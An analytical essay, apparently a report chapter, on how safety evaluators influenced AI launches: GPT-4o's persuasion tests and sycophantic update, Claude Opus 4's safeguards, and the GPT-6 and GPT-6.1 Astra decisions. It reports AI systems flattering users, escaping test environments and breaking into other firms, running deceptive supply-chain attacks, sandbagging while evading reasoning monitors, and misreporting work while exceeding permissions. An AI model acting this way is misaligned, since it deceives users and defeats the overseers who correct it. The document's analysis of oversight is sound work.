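Some automated tests take hours, but studies with people take much longer. In one persuasion test, OpenAI had participants listen to GPT-4o's voice or talk with it, then surveyed them again a week later to see whether any changes in their opinions had lasted. More than 3,800 people took part, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). A team that gets the finished model seven days before a launch cannot complete that study in time. The May launch covered text output only, so work on the voice could continue, and outside testers kept testing the model until late June.

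Evaluators who receive the final model late can partly compensate by testing earlier versions. OpenAI says that it tested GPT-4o throughout development, with a "final sweep" before the launch. This works if the last stages of training changed little, which evaluators can confirm only by testing the finished model. Two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research, tested the model's autonomy and capacity for scheming only after the text launch, so their results could not affect it.

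A short schedule also leaves no time to resolve a surprising result. Kahn and colleagues report that the tests were not fully finished or verified at launch, though the team had preliminarily assessed GPT-4o as safe. A safety researcher later found that the model seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, and told colleagues that the risk might be "high" rather than "medium". Under the 2023 framework, a high rating barred release unless safeguards lowered it. OpenAI replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw. It added that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely, a statement it repeated in Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024).

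Safe use is poor evidence about persuasion, because someone a chatbot has talked into a false belief will not report it as a fault. OpenAI's other answer is more plausible. The system card, published three months after the launch, puts GPT-4o only marginally above the line between low and medium risk, on thresholds OpenAI had registered in advance. In the text tests, GPT-4o's articles and conversations were overall no more persuasive than articles by professional writers, although they were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. But the card's section on persuasion does not describe the disputed tests, so outsiders cannot judge whether they were flawed. With more time, the evaluators might have settled the question while OpenAI could still have stopped the launch.

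Whoever sets the launch date therefore decides how much anyone will know about the model when it ships. By setting an early date, an executive can limit the evidence without suppressing a result or overruling anybody. In May 2024 the evaluators found nothing alarming. The model was quite possibly safe, but a rushed week of testing could also have missed a moderate danger.

### From months to days

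OpenAI's promise of more time does not seem to have lasted. Kahn and colleagues report that in September 2024 Altman pushed for a quick release of the next major model, o1, largely to impress investors. They also report that many teams under Murati thought the model wasn't ready but were overruled. Two members of the board's safety committee defended the release, saying o1 had been rigorously tested.

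In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the tests also had fewer resources and were less thorough, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one current tester called the new pace "reckless", and that some researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons.

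Fewer days don't necessarily mean worse tests, since an experienced team with automated tests can work faster than a new one. The complaint about thoroughness is harder to dismiss. When Obsolete, an online publication, asked about the story, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework, but a written procedure doesn't resolve a complaint about how much time staff get to follow it.

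GPT-4o had scored above low only in persuasion, a category that CyberScoop noted was missing from the updated framework. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that the omission was a mistake because language models were becoming so persuasive. An unnamed safety researcher outside OpenAI thought the change reasonable, partly because persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release. The dispute over GPT-4o supports the researcher's point about difficulty, but the change also let OpenAI avoid another such dispute.

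### The update of 25 April 2025

Ten days after publishing that framework, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o flatter people. The model praised bad ideas, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, a pattern that AI researchers call *sycophancy*. Most of what is known about the decision comes from an unusually frank post-mortem, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It describes four kinds of check on a new version:

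- **Offline evaluations.** Staff run the model on stored sets of questions to measure its mathematics, coding, conversation and personality.
- **Expert testing.** Experienced model designers spend time talking to the model and judge whether it behaves as OpenAI intends. Staff call these sessions "vibe checks".
- **Safety evaluations.** These can block a launch. They dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Models that might be at the frontier also get tests for catastrophic risks.
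- **A/B tests.** OpenAI looks at the ratings, preferences and usage of a small number of users who try the new version.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

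*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a fuller history, based on the New York Times' interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidates for the update and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers from one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and said it felt off.

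OpenAI's launch process for HH did not include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged flattery, but research on related problems was not yet part of the launch process.

OpenAI says it had to choose between launching the update and withholding it "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users in the A/B test had liked the model, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

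Complaints began at once. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On the night of Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the process took about 24 hours.

The March version, to which OpenAI had just returned, was also too sycophantic, though less so. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included the March one, had caused the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose the March update's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

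### Why the users' ratings won

The A/B result had practical advantages over the testers' unease. It came from actual customers, and because it was a number, staff could compare it with the results for other versions. It also lost little meaning as it passed up the company. An executive who hears that users prefer the new version and return more often understands roughly what the analyst meant, but "it feels slightly off" conveys little unless the tester is there to give examples. This fits March and Simon's point about shared vocabulary, since OpenAI had a figure for daily return but none for flattery.

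The figure also measured something the company wanted. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success for his product team. A tester who objected to HH was asking colleagues to give up a gain in that figure to avoid a harm that nobody had measured.

The A/B test, though, was close to worthless as evidence about flattery. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' approval and then judged it partly by users' approval. A model trained to please people will tend to score well on whether it pleases them, even if it does so by flattery. The good offline results did not correct this, because none of those tests measured sycophancy either. Only the objection was relevant to whether the model was sycophantic, but the executives may have thought that they had two favourable sources against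 one vague objection.

Averages also hide rare harms. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report an OpenAI estimate, made after August 2025, that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In an A/B test with 10,000 users, that would be about seven people. If the new version had seriously harmed all seven, the average rating would hardly have moved, and some of them might have given the new version a thumbs-up.

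OpenAI's A/B test weakened the testers' influence even though it measured something they were not assessing, which was whether people enjoyed the product. In the formal models, the second source covers the same question as the first. Evaluators who work beside a product team with millions of users will face this kind of competing evidence at every launch. They cannot control the results, which will usually favour the version that users like most.

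### Preference or weak evidence

Executives may have chosen the evidence that favoured a launch. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, came fairly close to this view in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), where he argued that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. The company also had earlier warnings. In March, Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked lieutenants to look into it.

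The testers' evidence may instead have been too weak to act on. OpenAI says that only some testers felt something was off, that they were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Their complaint was a serious warning if they had never complained before, but weak evidence if they had found something off in most earlier updates and those had turned out well. The post-mortem does not say how often they had complained.

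The New York Times' account differs on what the testers knew. A member of the Model Behavior team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH was off, and the article describes the fault as over-eagerness to prolong conversations and to validate users with extravagant language. Three employees said that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, which the article places before the decision. If that is right, the testers had identified the fault, and "slightly off" is a poor summary of what they knew. Neither account shows whether the specific complaint stayed in the channel or reached the people who decided and lost its detail later, in the post-mortem.

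It is also unclear who decided to launch. OpenAI writes that "we" did, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists who authorised the release among its open questions. If the product team decided, it was weighing an A/B result that measured its own success.

The evidence was weak, which explains why OpenAI did not cancel the update, but not why it didn't pause to collect better evidence. OpenAI's description of its choice doesn't mention the option of a short delay to test for sycophancy. Georgetown Law points to public datasets for such tests, including one from Anthropic, and OpenAI mentions no deadline like the one in May 2024. A preference for the favourable numbers better explains why OpenAI didn't wait. Still, neither account contains any sign that executives released the update believing it was harmful, and they withdrew it within days even though it had increased usage in the tests.

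The decision to launch HH probably depended on a choice OpenAI made in early 2023, when Turley, despite some researchers' doubts, arranged to measure how often people used ChatGPT. Two years later, the company still had no launch test for flattery. Executives therefore went into the decision with a precise case for launching HH and only a vague case against it, and they could have favoured the precise one in good faith.

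### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as formal grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and publish the known limitations of each update. For some launches, it planned an extra trial with volunteers.

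The evidence of change is strongest for OpenAI's tests and models. OpenAI was already working on a sycophancy evaluation in April, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its main conclusion was that it had to speed up that work. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. In a later post about tests that it and Anthropic had run on each other's models, OpenAI said it had further widened its evaluations.

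It is much harder to establish whether a tester's doubt can now stop a launch. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. GPT-5's better behaviour doesn't show that the review process changed, because better training alone could explain it. Proof would be a case where an update won its A/B test but OpenAI held it back because testers disliked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, writing about seven months after the HH launch, do not describe such a case.

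GPT-4o stayed available until 13 February 2026, and a family filed a new lawsuit over it that October, according to RSE Magazine's *OpenAI poursuivie après le décès d'une femme épileptique*.

The commercial pressure did not ease. In October 2025 Turley told all employees that the company faced a "Code Orange", his term for the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a target of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. A tester who objected to a popular update that autumn would have been arguing against the same measure as in April, daily users, which the company now had a deadline to increase.

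## Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra: restrictions when danger cannot be ruled out

OpenAI overruled the testers who disliked GPT-4o's April 2025 update because they could not show that it would do harm. A month later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a rule that reversed this burden of proof. Anthropic had to switch on stronger safeguards unless it could show that the model was too weak to need them. OpenAI reasoned similarly in August 2026 about Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra.

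### How a doubt becomes a restriction

Suppose that after a month of tests, evaluators estimate a 20% chance that a model could guide a beginner in making a biological weapon. A company that restricts models only when danger is more likely than not would release this one without restrictions. Given the same report, a company that restricts any model unless the chance is below 10% would restrict it because of the remaining doubt.

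The rule also changes who needs the evidence. In the example based on Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, where 30 of 100 AI models were dangerous, the evaluator needed a test to get any restrictions. An executive with a cut-off of 0.1 would restrict all 100 without a test, so the product manager now has to produce one. The best test he could design would leave the 70 safe models and 7 of the dangerous ones unrestricted.

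The stricter rule also changes the effect of incomplete testing. GPT-4o's evaluators had only a week and found nothing alarming, so the shortage of time favoured the launch. Under the stricter rule, an unfinished test doesn't rule out the danger, so the restrictions stay. An executive who wants an unrestricted launch therefore has a reason to give evaluators more time, but also a reason to prefer less rigorous tests.

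The rule of restricting a model when danger cannot be ruled out seems to give evaluators a lot of authority, because nobody can check how unsure they really are. That authority is limited because someone else usually decides whether the danger has been ruled out. At Anthropic in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made that decision.

### Claude Opus 4

The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic worried most about biological weapons. When it released the previous model in February 2025, it had warned that the next one might well need its stronger set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. Its staff had been preparing them for months.

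The system card that Anthropic published with Opus 4 describes the most direct test, a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders gave the internet-only plans an average of 25 per cent. Plans written with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, averaged 42 per cent, and those written with Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, about 2.5 times the internet-only score.

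Results from other tests were more mixed. Evaluators had the models work through long virology tasks and answer questions about laboratory images. They also asked for DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and get past screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. The models could meet either requirement, but none could reliably meet both for all ten pathogens. Outside specialists who questioned Opus 4 by hand reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested, especially in abilities relevant to dangerous uses.

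Anthropic said that it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, as it had for every earlier model, and that settling the question would take more study. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Time magazine that the model was too close to the threshold to rule out danger, but that the company was not claiming to know it was dangerous.

Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with the stronger protections on. Automated classifiers checked users' requests and the model's answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of material about weapons. To make the model harder to steal, Anthropic required two people to authorise sensitive access and limited how fast data could leave its systems. It called this step provisional and kept the option of lifting the protections. Shortly before the launch, it had also narrowed the security standard so that its defences no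 longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders.

Sonnet 4 was released the same day without these protections. This is the best evidence that the test results mattered, since a company that wanted the label for show could have given it to both models. But the margins of error in the trial were 11 points for Sonnet 4 and 13 for Opus 4, so the two ranges slightly overlap and the trial alone did not clearly separate the models. Somebody weighed it alongside the specialists' impressions and the other scores, and an evaluation team has the most influence when a decision depends on that kind of judgement.

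The evaluators' doubts affected only the conditions of Opus 4's launch. The rule required safeguards when danger could not be ruled out, and the safeguards were ready, so Anthropic released the model. Customers who never asked about pathogens would hardly have noticed the safeguards. Opus 4 is therefore a weak test of whether evaluators' doubts can outweigh a strong commercial interest.

### Astra in August 2026

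The Astra decision hurt OpenAI more, and it came at a bad time. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had escaped the test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, although Astra had no part in the attack.

In early August, a few days of internal tests showed a large advance in Astra's coding and cyber abilities. On the night of the 6th, OpenAI concluded from the scores and expert assessments that it could not rule out the Critical level, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). No earlier model had been above High. The company introduced isolated test environments, encrypted the model's weights, added monitors that read its written reasoning, and paused internal work on Astra that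 did not yet meet the new security requirements.

This was milder than OpenAI's written policy for a model at the Critical cyber level. The 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI had only failed to rule out that level, so it could stop part of the work and continue the rest. It had held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until stricter requirements were in place, and restarted it on 28 August.

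On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". On the public record, therefore, Astra was never officially Critical while its safeguards were officially inadequate, which is the situation the halt was written for.

The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the rollout began with selected customers on 3 September. This was 27 days after OpenAI announced its doubt. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cyber work, and vetted defenders were to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got a version trained to refuse requests for such work, with classifiers to catch any it did not refuse and a monitor that could stop a task if the model seemed to be exceeding its instructions.

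### Whether Astra was really Critical

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside Google's Chrome browser. The evaluators distrusted the result because in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it had memorised from its training. They therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra's success rate on this set was 31.5 per cent, and during the tests it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

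OpenAI's security experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They could supervise but not offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had taken control of the browser, but the experts found that the copy they were testing lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. Starting from an ordinary account, Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

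It is unclear whether one browser and one operating system count as "many" systems. Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. An executive who wanted to rate the model High could have cited these results.

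Later evidence favours the stricter reading. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published the results of a test on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route in. GPT-6 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A typical successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI attached many caveats, including that it had switched off the model's safeguards, that no human defenders were watching the network, and that a misconfigured router gave the model a better starting position than intended. The result still fits the second condition quite well, since the model received only an objective.

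OpenAI's evaluators could not have known this in September. They had strong but incomplete evidence, and OpenAI responded to the uncertainty by imposing restrictions.

### What OpenAI's leaders had seen by launch

AISI also tested whether Astra would stay within its instructions. It gave a pre-release version hard cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated everything outside the exercise. In some runs Astra attempted a *supply-chain attack*, planting malicious code in software that the target uses. It invented identities to deceive the simulated developers and made useful contributions to win their trust.

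AISI reported on this test on 28 September, more than three weeks after the launch. Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). If OpenAI's leaders had learned of the problem only then, they would have decided to release Astra without knowing about it.

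They had learned of at least part of it earlier. OpenAI's launch-day system card summarises AISI's findings. It reports the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent, when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It is unclear why AISI's later figure is so much higher. AISI was still running follow-up experiments at launch, and the two figures may come from different sets of runs or different ways of counting.

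The comparison with earlier models matters more than the difference between 12 and 29 per cent. OpenAI told the public that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning more likely to stay within what people had authorised. Its own tests supported this. In one, evaluators gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra never did. In AISI's test, however, Astra was more than four times as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to complete an attack. OpenAI's launch-day summary of the AISI test gives no figure for any earlier model.

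It is not publicly known whether the leaders had the comparison by 3 September. If they had it, they launched knowing that an outside test conflicted with one of their main safety claims; otherwise, they had a number without the context that made it worrying. The comparison might not have changed their decision, because AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks and Astra often suspected that its surroundings were simulated. Astra may therefore have behaved worse in the test than it would have on the real internet.

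OpenAI's leaders had other warnings. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version, and in 41 per cent of samples at one setting the model wrote that it was being tested. Because of this, Apollo advised that the low rates of bad behaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI's evaluators found that Astra was much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at hiding its intentions from monitors. When they told Astra to fail a test of dangerous knowledge on purpose and conceal this, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's.

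That finding weakens any conclusion that a danger has been ruled out. OpenAI determined that Astra was below the Critical level in biology because it scored under the thresholds on all four relevant tests. A low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could, and OpenAI admits that it probably could not detect a model that secretly underperformed. It found no sign that Astra had done so without being told to. Evaluators could still have argued from this limitation that Critical capability in biology could not be excluded, but OpenAI did not base its determination on that argument.

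On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the card to state that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable outside them. The evaluators may well have told the leaders this beforehand, since the internal reports are longer than the published ones.

### Whether the evaluators decided

The evaluators' findings clearly affected how and when OpenAI released Astra. The company rated the model Critical, stopped some of its work, delayed parts of the release and kept the most valuable cyber functions from most customers. It had a strong interest in selling the model widely, and there is no sign that it had planned these limits before the August tests. In the terms used for the invented virology case, the evaluators' influence was mostly informing and partly binding by rule, because the framework requires safeguards during development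 once a model is rated Critical.

The Hugging Face attack makes it hard to tell how much the evaluators influenced OpenAI's decisions. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gives two reasons for strengthening its safeguards, the attack and the preliminary evidence about Astra. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the attack. After the tests, it also paused Astra work that didn't comply with its security controls, but it had already begun to tighten those controls. Because its agents had just broken into another firm, OpenAI might have been nearly as careful with Astra even if the model had scored lower.

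OpenAI's leadership, rather than the evaluators, decided whether to release the model at all. The decision depended on whether the safeguards were sufficient, and leadership judged that they were after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, in line with OpenAI's written policy. The recommendation was evidently favourable or at least compatible with a launch, so there was no open disagreement that could show whose view would have prevailed.

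The leaders also chose how to weigh one finding against another. The evaluators had reported that Astra was harder to monitor. The leaders accepted this because other tests suggested that the model was less likely to misbehave, and they added monitoring to all of its outside work with tools, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost". That decision is defensible, but the reassuring evidence came from tests that the model could often recognise as tests.

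Nothing published suggests that the evaluators steered the decision by withholding results. The card includes findings that support each side. Among them are the failures on hardened targets in Irregular's tests, which weaken the case for the Critical label and which an evaluator who wanted restrictions would have had reason to leave out. But OpenAI chose what to publish, and its leaders may have seen the results presented differently.

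### Thresholds that can be declared or avoided

A sceptic could reply that the rule gave the evaluators no influence, because the thresholds are worded so loosely that a company can decide for itself when a model has crossed them. The terms "many", "hardened" and "critical" have no agreed meaning. OpenAI set indicative thresholds for its biology tests, some of which it called preliminary and based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, but it describes none for the cyber tests. Three weeks after the launch, it placed GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model related to Astra, below the Critical level. Sol had scored 81.7 per cent on ExploitBench and 5.5 per cent on the newer flaws. The Critical threshold lies somewhere between those results and Astra's, and the Safety Advisory Group decided where by judging "the totality of the evidence".

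Small technical choices can also move a model across a threshold. Astra scored 63 per cent on one biology test, below the threshold of 80. It had refused many questions, and OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate, which raised the score to 90. The adjustment is sensible because a refusal reveals little about what a model knows, but a company that preferred the lower score could have defended using it.

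A developer does not always lose by calling its model too dangerous for general use, because it is also telling customers and investors that it has built something very powerful. After the Hugging Face attack, calling Astra ordinary might have hurt OpenAI more than calling it dangerous if the model had later been involved in a second attack.

The usual reply is that precaution costs money, which makes it more believable than a statement that costs nothing. OpenAI expected its safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that they could slow or stop legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to cybersecurity. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, found that the safeguarded Astra answered 95.3 per cent of harmless biology requests, down from 99 per cent for GPT-5.6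 Sol. OpenAI also lost weeks of work and sales while competing with rivals.

By one measure, the Critical label took little away from ordinary users of Astra that previous safeguards had not already taken. They could get it to write a demonstration attack in only 2.4 per cent of OpenAI's test cases, compared with 92 per cent for defenders in Daybreak Blue. But the figure was already down to 5 per cent for ordinary users of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model rated High.

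How much a declaration burdens a company also depends on its timing. Anthropic announced its doubt about Opus 4 on the day the model's safeguards went live, and OpenAI declared Astra Critical on the day it said its safeguards were sufficient. By then each company had already built most of the protections, and the declaration cleared the way for a launch. OpenAI's statement of 7 August is better evidence that evaluators' doubts affected company decisions, because the safeguards were not ready and the company had to stop some of its work without knowing for how long. A company faces a harder decision when a finished model has a release date and no available safeguard can address the concerns raised by its test results. OpenAI was closer to that position a few weeks later with GPT-6.1 Astra.

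## The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and Codex, its tool for programmers. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan because of the results of internal tests. The news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and less than four weeks after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, the model it was meant to improve on.

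News outlets disagreed about how final the decision was. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, described a delay, whereas Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, wrote that the company had shelved the model. The most precise account, InfoCity's Russian summary of the Journal's story, *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), reports that OpenAI will not release this version but will train the underlying base model further to produce other GPT-6 models.

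### What the tests found

GPT-6.1 Astra wrote better than its predecessor and handled long tasks better. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it also showed less "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard, according to NDTV Profit. But it deceived users more often about what it had and had not done. It sometimes went ahead with work without asking permission, and it tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

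If a user asks for a spreadsheet to be completed and some figures are missing, a lazy model stops and says so, while a persistent one might log in to the company's accounting system to get them, then report that it only edited the spreadsheet. The gains and the faults may well have had the same cause, since training that rewards a model for finishing tasks can also reward it for getting round obstacles, including the need for permission. Jain described the choice as a trade-off and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done.

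OpenAI had met this problem before. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a long-running model whose persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. Staff using it internally saw failures that the pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access.

Jain told the Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal noted that the Journal's story did not name the evaluations. OpenAI disclosed no scores, no pass mark, and no count of the tests on which the model had done as well or better. Two declines would be alarming if OpenAI ran five tests, but might be chance if it ran fifty. The phrase "didn't quite" suggests a narrow miss, in which case the people who set the pass mark influenced the result as much as those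 who ran the tests. OpenAI usually publishes such figures in a system card when it releases a model, so withholding Astra also removed the usual occasion to publish them.

Outside experts approved of the decision but noticed gaps in what OpenAI had disclosed. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but pointed out that OpenAI had not said what it meant by "scope and authorisation". Barez also wanted a way to find out how the company had made the decision, and independent oversight of such choices.

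### The case for the evaluators' influence

OpenAI gave up a scheduled release of its most capable line of models, and Beaumont attributes the decision to concerns "voiced by its researchers". Customers would have noticed the improvements at once and many of the faults only later, if at all. After the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI had promised to let behaviour problems such as deception block a launch. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best public evidence that it kept this promise. However, the Astra evaluators had measured the fault, which made their case easier to argue than that of the GPT-4o testers.

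OpenAI's leaders had recently released GPT-6 Astra even though it was harder to monitor than earlier models, partly because other tests suggested that it was less likely to misbehave. The findings also undermined that argument for its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which exceeded its instructions more often.

No known rule forced the decision, and the Preparedness Framework has no threshold for misreporting work. The executives apparently had discretion, so the evaluations are better described as informing their decision than as binding it. There is also no sign that the evaluation team steered the decision. Jain publicly described the model's improvements as well as its faults, though the executives may have seen a different selection of results.

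The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI had scheduled the model for October, not for the conference on 29 September, and the Journal's story does not date the decision. OpenAI may have decided days or weeks earlier, in which case Jain's comments to the Journal could have been meant to lower developers' expectations before Altman went on stage.

### Other reasons to hold the model back

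By late September OpenAI's leaders had good reason to fear another incident. After the Hugging Face break-in, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the company's models seemed to have passed its own Critical level. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and one experimental model had got into an Australian health database. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to be offline exploited a network flaw and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI said the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

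Other developers had similar trouble. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google. Google disclosed its model's break-in only after the Journal asked about it. Given these incidents, a company that released a model it knew would overstep its permissions would have had no excuse if the model broke into a customer's systems.

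Evaluators may still influence a decision made under this kind of pressure. After a summer of break-ins, an executive might hold a model back at a lower risk than before, so the same test results could have led to a launch in March and a cancellation in September. But the pressure alone did not stop OpenAI from releasing models. It launched GPT-6 Astra after the Hugging Face break-in, and it released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before the shelving, as Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*. GPT-6.1 Astra differed from those models in its test results, but it could also do more without supervision, which might have worried an executive whatever the tests found.

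After the escape of 20 September, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. InfoCity reports that the pause did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra, which counts against the pause as an explanation for the shelving. The pause could still have contributed indirectly if engineers needed more training runs to fix the faults and could not start them in time for October.

Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. On 30 September, two days after news of the shelving, an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition regulator, was investigating several AI developers. Axios reported that the investigation had been under way for weeks, so OpenAI's lawyers may already have known about it. The day after the shelving was reported, AI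 executives were also due to meet President Donald Trump at the White House. A company under investigation has reason to be careful and to be seen as careful, and the shelving would have served both purposes.

Altman had wanted slower development for months, at least in public. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reported his support in July. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that he discussed a voluntary pause with staff in September. A few days later, he argued in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that safety, not business pressure, must set the pace. Like the leaders Rovner studied, Altman had committed himself publicly, in his case to caution, so an alarming report suited him.

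But he also wanted rivals to slow down, and shelving a model unilaterally helps them. When he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on 30 November, they cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The sacrifice may have made their appeal more credible, but they probably did not want it for its own sake. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that the more companies talk about slowing down, the less seems to change, and called for government regulation instead.

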